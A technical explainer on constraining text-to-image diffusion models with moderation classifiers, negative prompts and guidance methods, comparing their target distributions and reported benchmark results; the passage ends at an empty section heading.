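# Using safety classifiers to constrain diffusion models through negative prompts and guidance

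## Diffusion sampling and moderation classifiers

A diffusion model is an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until an image remains. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 turn written prompts into pictures this way, and all can produce content their operators forbid, such as nudity or gore. A common safeguard is a moderation classifier, a separate model that scores the finished picture for forbidden content. If the score is too high, the operator withholds the picture.

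A filter of this kind runs after the generator has finished, so it can only block. If a request for a beach scene happens to produce a picture that violates the policy, the user receives nothing. But the generator takes dozens of steps to produce a picture, and a small push at each step can change the result. A push away from nudity might have turned the same request into an acceptable beach scene. The push can come from a negative prompt, which is text naming unwanted content, or from the moderation classifier itself. If the same classifier is used to guide generation and check the result, its mistakes can affect the pictures as well as the decisions about whether to block them. Whether classifier guidance is workable depends on what data the sampler has at each step and what a classifier can measure in it.

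### From noise to picture

Training runs in the opposite direction from generation. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, took clean images and mixed them with Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) at one of 1,000 levels. At level $t$ the noisy image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, with one random value for every value in the image, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the proportions of image and noise. At low levels $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the picture is almost intact. At level 1,000 it is close to 0 and the picture is almost entirely noise. A neural network with weights $\theta$ receives $x_t$ and $t$ and estimates $\epsilon$. This estimate is the noise prediction, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, and training reduces the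 squared difference between it and the noise that was added.

Once the network has supplied a value for the noise, the mixing formula has only one unknown left. Solving for it gives the predicted clean image, the model's estimate at an intermediate step of what the finished image will be:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Stopping there, after one step, would give a poor result. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) points out that many different clean images could have led to the same very noisy $x_t$, and a network that minimises squared error predicts something like their average, which is blurry. So the sampler moves only part of the way. DDIM, a widely used sampler, mixes the predicted clean image and the predicted noise again in the proportions of a slightly lower noise level, feeds the result back to the network, and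 repeats. The original sampler of Ho and colleagues also adds a little fresh noise each time and goes through all 1,000 levels. DDIM can skip most of them. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses it with 50 steps.

Ho and colleagues found that large-scale features appeared first in the predicted clean image during sampling, and details appeared last. Ordinary safety classifiers work on clean pictures, and the predicted clean image is the closest thing to one available before sampling ends. Early in the run, however, it may show a human figure without showing whether the figure is clothed.

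The noise prediction also yields the score, which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable under the model. Formally it is the gradient of the log-probability:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution of noisy images at level $t$. The minus sign is there because noise leads away from plausible images, so the way back runs against it. What makes the score convenient for steering is that conditions simply add to it. By Bayes' rule, if $S(x_t)$ is the score and $S(x_t\mid c)$ is the score under a condition $c$ (a class label, a caption, "contains no nudity"),

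$$S(x_t\mid c) = S(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(c\mid x_t)$$

The last term contains the probability that a noisy image satisfies the condition, which a classifier can estimate. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents the main steering methods as different approximations of this term, which usually can't be computed exactly.

Stable Diffusion runs its sampling steps on a compressed form of the image instead of on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder that turns the latent back into an image. The decoder runs once, at the end of sampling. They designed it this way to reduce computation, as they reported that a strong pixel-based model needed about five days on one high-end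 graphics processor to produce 50,000 images. An image classifier cannot take a latent as input, so a system that checks images partway through sampling has to decode the predicted clean latent first.

Newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 are flow-matching models, whose networks predict a velocity (the difference between noise and clean image) instead of the noise. The formulas in noise notation hold for both diffusion and flow-matching models, because Lai and colleagues prove that noise, score, clean-image and velocity predictions can be converted into one another by simple algebra. *Guidance as Variance Matching* adds that the usual guidance rule produces the same sampler whether it is applied to clean-image, noise or velocity predictions.

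### Classifier-free guidance

The prompt enters through a text encoder, which turns the words into vectors that the network receives along with the noisy image. In practice this influence alone is often too weak, and most text-to-image systems strengthen it with a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blanked out the condition at random for a fraction of the examples (10 percent is typical), so that a single network learned to predict noise both with a condition and without one. At each sampling step the network runs both ways, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

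$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, $c$ is the user's prompt, and $s$ is the guidance scale. With $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $s=1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Values above 1 make images follow the prompt more closely but usually make them less varied. Ho and Salimans wrote the same rule with a weight $w = s-1$. Both conventions are in use, so a reported guidance strength is hard to interpret without knowing which one the paper follows.

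A single pixel is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose its noisy value is 0.8 on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), at a level where $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}=0.8$ and $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}=0.6$. The network predicts noise of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the setting of Na and colleagues, the guided prediction is

$$0.2 + 7.5\times(0.5-0.2) = 2.45$$

The predicted clean value without the prompt would be (0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.85, a very light grey. With the prompt but no amplification, it would be about 0.63. The guided prediction gives (0.8 − 0.6 × 2.45) / 0.8, or about −0.84, which is nearly black. If the next noise level has proportions of 0.82 and 0.57, DDIM sets the pixel to 0.82 × (−0.84) + 0.57 × 2.45, roughly 0.71, whereas the unamplified prediction would have left it at about 0.80. Amplification therefore lowers the estimate of the final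 pixel by about 1.47 but the noisy pixel by less than 0.1. These small changes add up over 50 steps, and each one also changes the input for the network's next prediction.

Classifier-free guidance is so named because its formula contains no classifier. Ho and Salimans showed that if both predictions were exact, the bracketed difference would be proportional to the gradient of an implicit classifier, which measures how much more probable the noisy image is with the prompt than without it. Real networks' predictions are not exact, so their difference need not be the gradient of any classifier. A negative prompt uses the same formula, which Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* with the unwanted text in place of the empty prompt.

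### What a moderation classifier returns

A moderation classifier takes an image, sometimes with a written instruction, and outputs one or more scores for how strongly the image resembles forbidden content. It flags the image if a score is above a set threshold. A false alarm is an acceptable image that gets flagged, and a miss is a forbidden image that does not. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

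When forbidden images are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct catches. If 20 of 1,000 images break the policy, a classifier that catches 90 percent of forbidden images and flags 10 percent of acceptable ones will correctly flag 18 images and wrongly flag 98. A filter would deny users those 98 images, while a steering system would alter them, which is a milder fault if the changes are small. Unlike blocking, steering by gradient also requires the score behind the classifier's decision and a measure of how that score changes with the image, because a yes or no doesn't show which way to adjust the image.

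Research on safe image generation relies on a small group of classifiers. NudeNet is an open-source detector that draws boxes around body parts and gives each a label and a confidence score; *SafeVision* (2025) counts 18 labels. Researchers configure it differently. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses a confidence threshold of 0.6. *SHIFT* (2026) uses the same threshold and counts nine classes of exposed body part, including feet, armpits and bellies, so an ordinary picture of a swimmer could be flagged. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raises the threshold to 0.8 because NudeNet produces many false positives at lower settings. These differences make nudity rates hard to compare across papers.

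Several other classifiers build on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to place pictures and texts in a common space, where a picture lies close to words that describe it. Q16 compares a picture's position in that space with two learned reference points, one for morally acceptable images and one for objectionable ones, and determines which is nearer. It covers inappropriate content in general, so *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* applies it only to categories other than nudity. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter checks images for 20 sensitive concepts such as "nude" and "porn". Other CLIP-based scorers put a small trained component on top of CLIP's image features, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes one for sexual content. To steer away from violence, Na and colleagues added no trained component and measured safety as the negative of CLIP's similarity between the image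 and a phrase about violence.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can also judge whether an image is safe. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) steered generation with NudeNet and used two of these models for a second opinion on the results. It asked LLaVA a yes-or-no question about nudity and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a probability, with 0.5 as the cut-off. GPT-4o refused to score some images, and these were counted as unsafe. Vision-language models cover more kinds of content than a body-part detector does, but they are large and slow, which matters much more when a sampler needs an answer at each of 50 steps than when checking finished images.

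*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested five conventional safety classifiers, including NudeNet and Q16, and three built on vision-language models. The test set held about 10,000 images in 11 categories of unsafe content, some from the web and some AI-generated. Each classifier received an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. The average was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images, but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Even the best performer, GPT-4V, overlooked some neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos. Classifiers trained only on real photographs, including NudeNet, did worse on AI-generated images, which often have an artistic style or a grid layout. This matters for steering because every image the classifier receives there is AI-generated, and most are unfinished.

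Part of the error comes from the labels. Three of the researchers did the labelling themselves, and their agreement was 0.47, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Scores also depend on the test procedure. Google reported an F1 of 64.2 percent for its moderation model ShieldGemma-2 on the sexual category of *UnsafeBench*, whereas *KidsNanny* (2026) measured 76.68 percent and suggested that the threshold, the wording of the instruction or the choice of images might explain the gap. Since one classifier's score can differ by 12 points between two laboratories, a difference of a few points between steering methods from separate papers is weak evidence that either is better.

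### Test prompts and measures

Ring-A-Bell, P4D, UnlearnDiff and MMA-Diffusion are collections of adversarial prompts, and most results on safe generation are based on one or more of them. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of these prompts that yield an image a detector calls unsafe, so a lower rate is safer. Some papers report its complement, the defense success rate. On 250 violence prompts from Ring-A-Bell, with GPT-4o as judge, Na and colleagues found an attack success rate of 96 percent for the unmodified generator SDXL and 89 percent for FLUX. The nudity part of their test used only 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts, so with one image per prompt, each image changes the rate by about one percentage point.

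*Example-Based Spatial Guidance* warns that a low flag rate does not show that the picture still fits the request. A generator that answered every request with a grey square would have an attack success rate of zero. To measure how a safeguard affects harmless requests, researchers generate images from the captions in COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday photographs, and compute two scores. FID compares the statistics of visual features in the generated images with those in a reference set, and lower means closer. The CLIP score measures how well each image matches its prompt, and higher is better. For unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, Na and colleagues report an FID of 23.22 and a CLIP score of 31.96 on 3,000 images. FID tends to be higher when computed from fewer images, so the FIDs of around 50 that they report for several newer generators, based on 1,000 images, do not mean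 that those generators are worse.

Neither number measures how much the safeguard changes an image. To measure this, Na and colleagues generate each image with and without the safeguard and subtract the perceptual distance between the two from 1. They call the result prior preservation. A value of 1 means the safeguard changed nothing, which is ideal for a harmless prompt. For an adversarial prompt, it would mean the safeguard left the unsafe image unchanged, so the value is informative there only alongside the attack success rate.

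## What it means to constrain a sampler

A generator given the same prompt many times, with fresh noise each time, produces some kinds of images often and others rarely. A safeguard changes those proportions. Two safeguards with the same attack success rate can have very different effects on acceptable images. To compare them, it helps to know each safeguard's target, the distribution of images it would produce if it worked exactly as designed.

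### Three targets

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the unguided generator produces image $x$, and let $q(x)$ be the probability that $x$ is unsafe. Assume for now that a classifier supplies $q$ without error.

The simplest constraint is rejection. The operator generates an image, discards it if $q$ is above a threshold, and tries again until one passes. Images below the threshold keep their relative probabilities.

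Conditioning has no threshold. It weights each image by its probability of being safe:

$$p_{\text{cond}}(x) \propto p(x)\,\bigl(1-q(x)\bigr)$$

The sign $\propto$ means the weights still have to be divided by their total. Bayes' rule gives the same expression for the distribution of images given that they are safe.

A negative prompt leads somewhere else. It subtracts, with a strength $\lambda$, the difference that the unwanted text makes to the score. With exact predictions that difference is the gradient of the implicit classifier, here $\log q$, so the sampler follows the gradient of $\log p - \lambda\log q$. This is the score of

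$$p_{\text{neg}}(x) \propto \frac{p(x)}{q(x)^{\lambda}}$$

A negative prompt divides by the probability of being unsafe, whereas conditioning multiplies by the probability of being safe. To see how much the two differ, suppose that a prompt for a beach scene yields clothed walkers, swimmers and nude figures, and that some of the swimmers wear too little for the operator's policy.

| | Clothed walkers | Swimmers | Nude figures |
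|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided probability $p$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability of being unsafe $q$ | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Rejection at 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Conditioning | 0.734 | 0.260 | 0.006 |
| Negative prompt, $\lambda=1$ | 0.982 | 0.016 | 0.002 |

Before rescaling, the weights are 0.594, 0.21 and 0.005 for conditioning, and 60, 1 and about 0.1 for the negative prompt. The negative prompt nearly eliminates the swimmers, although 70 percent of those pictures are acceptable. Dividing by $q$ separates images most sharply where $q$ is already small. A picture with $q=0.001$ gets ten times the weight of one with $q=0.01$, although few operators would care about the difference.

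The negative-prompt target has the lowest share of unsafe images, at 1.6 percent, compared with 19.1 percent without a safeguard, 10.7 percent under rejection and 9.1 percent under conditioning. Most of the unsafe images that remain under conditioning are of swimmers. An operator who finds 9.1 percent too high can raise the safe probability to a power and use $p(x)(1-q(x))^\lambda$. With $\lambda=4$, the shares of the three kinds of image are 0.889, 0.111 and about one in a million. The unsafe share falls to 4.2 percent, with less nudity than under the negative prompt and almost seven times as many swimmers.

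Rejection samples its target exactly and needs no steering. In the example, nine out of ten attempts pass, but rejection takes many more attempts when a prompt produces mostly unsafe images. *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that NudeNet flagged 96.2 percent of the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the MMA-Diffusion prompts. At that rate, an operator would need about 26 attempts for each image that passes.

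### When the negative-prompt target does not exist

Probabilities have to add up to 1. With three kinds of image, dividing by the total always achieves this, but with continuous values the total can be infinite. Suppose the unguided distribution of a single number $x$ is a bell curve, $p(x)\propto e^{-x^2/2}$, and the unwanted content lies near zero, with $q(x)=e^{-x^2/2}$. The ratio $p/q^\lambda$ is constant along the infinite line when $\lambda=1$ and grows without limit as $x$ moves away from zero when $\lambda=2$, so neither case gives a probability distribution. The conditioning target $p(1-q)$ avoids this problem because it never exceeds $p$, so its total is at most 1.

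Pixel values in finished images have a limited range, so the total stays finite as long as $q$ stays above zero. Noisy images and latents are unbounded, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them. Even when the target is valid, it can put most of its weight on strange images just because their $q$ is very low.

Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, measured this drift on artificial data with 12 clusters in three dimensions, three of them unwanted. They knew every score exactly, so network error did not affect the results. They compared the samples with the conditioning target using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Without guidance the distance was 3.6. The negative-prompt rule reduced it to 2.7 at a strength of 0.1, but the distance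 rose to 20.5 at strength 1 and to 102 at strength 3, where only half the samples lay near any acceptable cluster. The average probability of being unsafe fell throughout, so a test that measured only safety would have shown steady improvement.

### Guidance on noisy images

A sampler can miss even a valid target, because it steers noisy images while the target concerns clean ones. Let $w(x_0)$ be the weight that a target gives to a clean image, such as $1-q(x_0)$ or $1/q(x_0)$. The correct weight for a noisy image is the average of $w$ over all the clean images it could have come from:

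$$p_t^{\text{target}}(x_t) \propto p_t(x_t)\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(x_0)\mid x_t\bigr]$$

Guidance does this in a different order. It first takes the posterior probability that the image now forming is unsafe given its noisy state, which is already an average of $q$ over those clean images, and then applies the weighting formula to that average. The order doesn't matter for conditioning, because the average of $1-q$ equals 1 minus the average of $q$, but it does matter for a negative prompt. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from a clothed walker with $q = 0.01$ or a nude figure with $q = 0.95$. The correct weight is the average of 1/0.01 and 1/0.95, about 50.5. Guidance instead uses the posterior, 0.48, and gets a weight of 1/0.48, about 2.1, which is too small by a factor of 24. Because this error varies from one noisy image to the next, guidance can also push in the wrong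 direction. Takagi and Sugiyama note that powers of $1-q$ other than the first have the same problem.

In *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, Chen, Xu and Bu (2026) illustrated the mismatch between the intended target and the samples by using ordinary guidance towards one of two overlapping clusters in a plane. As they increased the strength, the mean of the intended target moved only slightly, while the samples separated much more. At a strength of 5, the samples bunched too tightly, and some landed where the original distribution had little probability. *What does guidance do?* (2024) cites a Gaussian counterexample by Bradley and Nakkiran in which the guided sampler provably does not sample from its nominal target distribution.

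Another difficulty, according to *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025), is that the guided densities at successive noise levels do not belong to any valid diffusion process, so following their scores does not necessarily lead from one density to the next. To address this, the paper proposes generating an image with little or no guidance, then repeatedly adding some noise and removing it with guidance.

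The distribution that guidance actually produces is known exactly only in simple cases. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solved a model in which the prompt yields several clusters and the empty prompt yields one broad bell curve. Guidance above the ordinary strength increased each cluster's distance from the centre and concentrated samples around the image generated from all-zero starting noise. Their solution covers guidance towards a condition and does not extend to negative strengths, although the averaging argument holds for either sign.

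### When the classifier is wrong

So far $q$ has been correct, but suppose the classifier gives nude figures a score of 0.005 when the true probability is 0.95. Rejection then accepts every image, and nude figures stay at 10 percent. Conditioning raises them to 11 percent, because it removes some swimmers and redistributes their probability among the remaining images. The negative-prompt target raises them to about 25 percent, because it favours the images with the lowest scores. A target built on an estimated $q$ therefore constrains the classifier's scores, and it constrains the content only as far as those scores are right. The sampler adds further errors because it has to estimate the posterior from noisy images.

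### Repulsion from unsafe reference images

The safe denoiser of Kim and colleagues aims at a target in which each image is either safe or unsafe, with nothing in between. Conditioning and rejection coincide in that case, because every $q$ is 0 or 1. The method follows from a simple identity. If the posterior at a noisy image is $q_t$, the model's predicted clean image is a weighted average of two others, the prediction for safe images and the prediction for unsafe ones:

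$$\hat{x}_0 = (1-q_t)\,\hat{x}_{\text{safe}} + q_t\,\hat{x}_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Solving for the safe prediction gives

$$\hat{x}_{\text{safe}} = \hat{x}_0 + \frac{q_t}{1-q_t}\,\bigl(\hat{x}_0-\hat{x}_{\text{unsafe}}\bigr)$$

This resembles a negative prompt, but the strength depends on the image. It is 0.11 when the posterior is 0.1, and 9 when the posterior is 0.9. In a two-dimensional test, Kim and colleagues found that half the correct strength left samples in the unsafe region, while double the strength pushed them out of both the unsafe region and the safe area around it.

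The implementation estimates the unsafe prediction by averaging 515 unsafe images, with more weight on those that could plausibly have produced the current noisy image. Calculating the exact strength of the push away from this prediction would require a comparison with all the safe training data at every step, which is far too much to process. The implementation instead uses the average plausibility of the unsafe images multiplied by a hand-tuned constant. It also switches the push off after the early steps, because the averaged images interfered with detail late in sampling. The theorem about the target doesn't cover these changes.

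On MMA-Diffusion, the method alone reduced the attack success rate from 96.2 to 63.3 percent. SAFREE, which edits the prompt's text vectors to weaken unsafe words, reduced it to 60.1 percent, and the two combined reduced it to 46.9 percent. Combining them added 0.02 seconds per image to SAFREE's running time. On harmless captions, FID improved from 25.29 to 22.55, while the CLIP score fell slightly, from 30.98 to 30.66. However, Kim and colleagues chose the reference images by the same criterion that defined a successful attack, a nudity probability above 0.6, so part of the gain may be specific to that detector. When they removed one dog breed from an ImageNet generator, the breed disappeared, but precision (a measure of realism) fell from 0.72 to 0.62 and recall (a measure of variety) fell from 0.63 to 0.58.

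Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, derived the repulsion from an energy that rises as an image moves away from the reference set. Its gradient is proportional to

$$Z(x)\,\Bigl[x-\sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i\Bigr]$$

where the $y_i$ are the unsafe references, the weights $w_i$ favour the nearest ones, and $Z$ shrinks towards zero when all of them are far away. The safe denoiser's push has this form, apart from a scaling factor. So, approximately, does that of Shielded Diffusion, which acts only when the predicted clean image comes within a set radius of a reference. The formula gives a force but does not specify which distribution of images will result, so it moves away from the idea of an explicit target.

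Kim, Kim and Park add an argument about when to push samples away from unsafe regions. They borrow control-barrier functions from robotics, which are positive in safe regions and negative in unsafe ones. They prove that, for a fixed total amount of pushing, pushing earlier gives a better lower bound on the safety margin at a chosen deadline. The proof assumes that the push points away from the unsafe region near its boundary and that the generator's own motion there is weak, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Switching the push off after the deadline is safe only if the unguided sampler then stays in the safe region.

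Their experiments agree with the theory. Attack success was lowest when the push covered only the first 20 or 40 percent of sampling, even when every schedule had the same total strength. On a model they had fine-tuned to memorise its training images, stopping early reduced copying nearly as much as pushing almost to the end, and gave an FID of 32.44 instead of 43.07.

Combined with SAFREE, Safety-Guided Flow lowered attack success on Ring-A-Bell to 5.1 percent, from 12.7 percent for the safe denoiser. That test has only 79 prompts, so the number of flagged images fell from ten to four. On MMA-Diffusion, which has 1,000 prompts, the rate fell from 46.9 to 42.3 percent, a smaller drop but less likely to be due to chance. FID was about one point worse than with the safe denoiser. The added time was 0.10 seconds per image with 515 references and 0.48 seconds with 3,200.

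### Subtracting an unwanted distribution

Reference images can only repel a sampler from their own neighbourhood. Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, modelled the whole unwanted distribution $\pi^-$ alongside a wanted one, $\pi^+$, and subtracted one from the other:

$$\pi^{\text{sign}}(x) = (1+\alpha)\,\pi^+(x) - \alpha\,\pi^-(x)$$

The values always sum to 1, but some can be negative, and then the result is not a probability distribution. In the beach example, let $\pi^+$ be the unguided generator and $\pi^-$ the distribution of its unsafe images, which is 3 percent clothed walkers, 47 percent swimmers and 50 percent nude figures. With $\alpha=0.236$, the ratio of unsafe to safe images in the original output, the subtraction reproduces the conditioning target exactly. With $\alpha=0.5$, the values for the three groups become 0.884, 0.214 and −0.099.

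A sampler can't produce something with a negative probability. Liao and colleagues prove that theirs never enters the negative region, as long as it follows the equations exactly. It also omits some acceptable images, those with positive values. In the example, the positive values add up to about 1.099, so the sampler has to leave out 0.099 worth of them. Liao and colleagues call the omitted part a buffer region, which lies between the images the sampler can reach and the negative region. No general formula gives its exact location.

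The sampler starts from the velocity for wanted images and pushes it away from the velocity for unwanted ones, with strength

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\alpha\,r_t}{(1+\alpha)-\alpha\,r_t}$$

Here $r_t$ is the probability of the current noisy image under the unwanted distribution divided by its probability under the wanted one. With $\alpha=0.5$, the strength is 0.5 at a ratio of 1 and 2 at a ratio of 2, and it grows without limit as the ratio approaches 3, which creates the barrier. Real samplers move in finite steps, so Liao and colleagues keep the denominator above a minimum and may cap the strength, which makes the barrier less absolute in practice than in the theorem. They estimate the ratio either with a classifier trained on noisy images or by updating it along the sampling path.

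For nudity, they trained two small sets of add-on weights for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one on safe outputs and the other on unsafe outputs for the same prompts. Attack success on Ring-A-Bell fell from 15.19 to 6.33 percent, or from 12 images to 5 if they used the same 79 prompts as Kim and colleagues. The average nudity score fell from 0.180 to 0.125, compared with 0.146 for SAFREE and 0.157 for the safe denoiser, and the CLIP score stayed about the same. The main drawback is that the method requires training. In a separate ImageNet experiment, the classifier that estimated the ratio needed about 10 percent of the original model's training compute and added about 10 percent to running time and memory.

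### Reweighting a batch of images

Takagi and Sugiyama object that most negative guidance handles one image at a time and doesn't specify a distribution that it would approach with more computation. Their method, positive-unlabeled steering, targets $p(x)(1-q(x))^\lambda$ and generates a whole batch together. At each step, it applies an existing form of negative guidance to every image in the batch, then uses positive-unlabeled learning to train a small classifier to distinguish unwanted examples from the current batch. The batch is unlabeled and contains both acceptable and unwanted images, but if the unwanted share is known, the classifier's error on acceptable images can be calculated by subtraction.

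Each image also has a weight, which falls if the classifier rates the image as likely to be unwanted and includes a correction for how far the guidance has departed from the original generator. When the weights become too uneven, the sampler copies images with high weights and drops those with low ones. Over the whole run, the classifier's contributions cancel between successive steps, so only its final version, which is applied to clean images, affects the target. A classifier that is inaccurate at noisy steps therefore makes sampling less efficient but doesn't change the target.

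On the 12-cluster data, the samples had an average probability of 0.012 of being unwanted, the same as samples drawn using the exact conditioning scores. Their distance from the target was 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the exact sampler. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) presents a method that keeps a running estimate of the posterior for each image. Its samples were slightly closer to the target, at 1.6, but their average probability of being unwanted was 0.052.

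Takagi and Sugiyama then used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate images of a café terrace at night while avoiding Van Gogh's style. With 128 images per batch, a separate style detector assigned the unwanted style an average probability of 0.235, and the FID was 28.10. With 64 images per batch, these results worsened to 0.276 and 33.46. The proof that the method is exact requires an unlimited batch and applies to a variant that trains the classifier on a separate batch, so the method is approximate when batches are finite.

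The batch is also the main drawback, since a user who wants one picture has to generate all 128. For comparison, Takagi and Sugiyama generated images without guidance and kept the quarter that their detector rated least like Van Gogh, which gave an average of 0.238. This filter needs four attempts per accepted picture, so it takes far less computation than a batch when one picture is enough. However, it had the advantage of using the same detector that measured the result. They tested the guidance method on object classes and a painting style, but not on nudity or violence.

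## Negative prompts and when they take effect

A negative prompt needs no reference images, batch or extra training, so it is the easiest of these methods to add to an existing generator. Users mostly fill it with words like "blurry" or "bad anatomy" to improve picture quality, but an operator can also use it for safety by adding words like "nudity" or "blood".

### Two formulas

The usual form takes the rule for classifier-free guidance and puts the unwanted text, $c^-$, in place of the empty prompt:

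$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^-) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^-)\bigr]$$

The network still runs twice per step, so this costs nothing extra. The other form keeps the empty prompt and subtracts a separate term with its own scale $\lambda$. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, write it as

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \lambda\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^-) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

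This needs a third run of the network, but the operator can set the strength of removal without changing how closely the image follows the prompt. If the first term of the second formula is the guided prediction from classifier-free guidance, setting $\lambda=s-1$ gives the first formula. In the first formula, a guidance scale of 7.5 therefore fixes the strength of removal at 6.5, and at a scale of 1 the negative prompt has no effect.

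For the pixel in the earlier example, the network predicted noise of 0.2 with the empty prompt and 0.5 with the user's prompt, and guidance at 7.5 made the pixel nearly black. Suppose the network predicts 0.4 with the unwanted text, which would also darken the pixel. The first formula gives 0.4 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 1.15 instead of 2.45, which changes the predicted clean value from −0.84 to 0.14, a mid-grey. A separate term with $\lambda=1$ gives 2.25 and a clean value of −0.69, so most of the darkening remains.

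A negative prompt names the unwanted content without negating it, because the negation is done by arithmetic on the model's predictions. Writing "a man without a mustache" in the ordinary prompt instead requires the text encoder to represent an absence, which encoders do badly. In *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a friendly monster, "not scary", that typically comes out scary anyway. In *VSF*, Guo and Du (2025) report that asking for a scientist who is not wearing glasses often produces glasses, sometimes more often than just asking for a scientist. They also tested the generator Qwen-Image on requests for objects without an essential part, such as a bicycle without wheels. On a scale where 1 means the part was always missing, a negative prompt scored 0.19 and a negation in the ordinary prompt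 scored 0.10.

### The delayed effect

Ban and colleagues made the first detailed study of when a negative prompt acts during sampling. They ran Stable Diffusion 2 for 30 steps and examined its cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each patch of the forming image responds to each word.

When "glasses" was in the ordinary prompt for a picture of a woman, the attention map for that word settled on her face within the first four steps. When "glasses" was the negative prompt, the map didn't reach her face until step 8. The network makes its two predictions separately from the same noisy image, and only the subtraction combines them. The prediction for "glasses" doesn't use the word "woman", so its map can't settle on a face until earlier steps have formed one. Similarly, when "rusty" was the negative prompt, its map settled on a coin only after the coin had appeared.

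To measure the delay, Ban and colleagues divided the strength of attention to the negative word by the strength of attention to the most closely related word in the ordinary prompt, such as "woman" for "glasses". They averaged this ratio over 10 prompt pairs and 10 random seeds. For nouns, the ratio started near 1, peaked at step 5 and then fell. They attribute the fall to the object disappearing from the picture. For adjectives, the ratio started below 1, rose from step 5 and levelled off around step 10.

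The ratio measures how much attention a word attracts but not where in the picture that attention falls. It can therefore be near 1 at the start, when the run with the negative prompt is still placing an object in the middle of the frame regardless of the scene. The ratio also doesn't measure removal directly, so experiments that switch the negative prompt on and off give better evidence on timing.

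### Cancellation and reverse activation

Ban and colleagues propose that a negative prompt deletes an object by cancellation. The model predicts the object in the same place under both the positive and negative prompts, so subtracting one prediction from the other leaves little of it. In a successful removal of a potted plant, attention to the negative word reached the plant's location between steps 4 and 7. In a failed removal, it arrived at step 8, when the plant was almost complete, and only fine details changed. The last step at which removal still works probably varies from picture to picture, because other tests removed objects even when the negative prompt was introduced later.

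A negative prompt can cancel an object only if the ordinary prompt leads to it. If the ordinary prompt doesn't, subtracting the object in the first few steps can make it appear, which Ban and colleagues call reverse activation. In their example, the picture had no glasses when they used no negative prompt, but it had glasses when they applied "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps.

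In their explanation, subtracting an object's pattern from an almost uniform background leaves an outline, just as adding it would. The network then treats the outline as a partly formed object, and its prediction for the ordinary prompt shifts towards completing it. The subtraction suppresses the object while the negative prompt is active, but the shift remains after the negative prompt is removed, so the object appears.

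They tested the first part with five prompt pairs and 10 seeds, and found that a negative prompt increased the object's share of the ordinary prediction. As evidence for the second part, they report that noise predictions at successive steps have a cosine similarity of up to 99.5 percent, where 100 percent means the same direction. This evidence is weaker, because successive predictions mostly describe the same noise in almost the same image and would be similar even if no object were emerging.

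### Which steps to use

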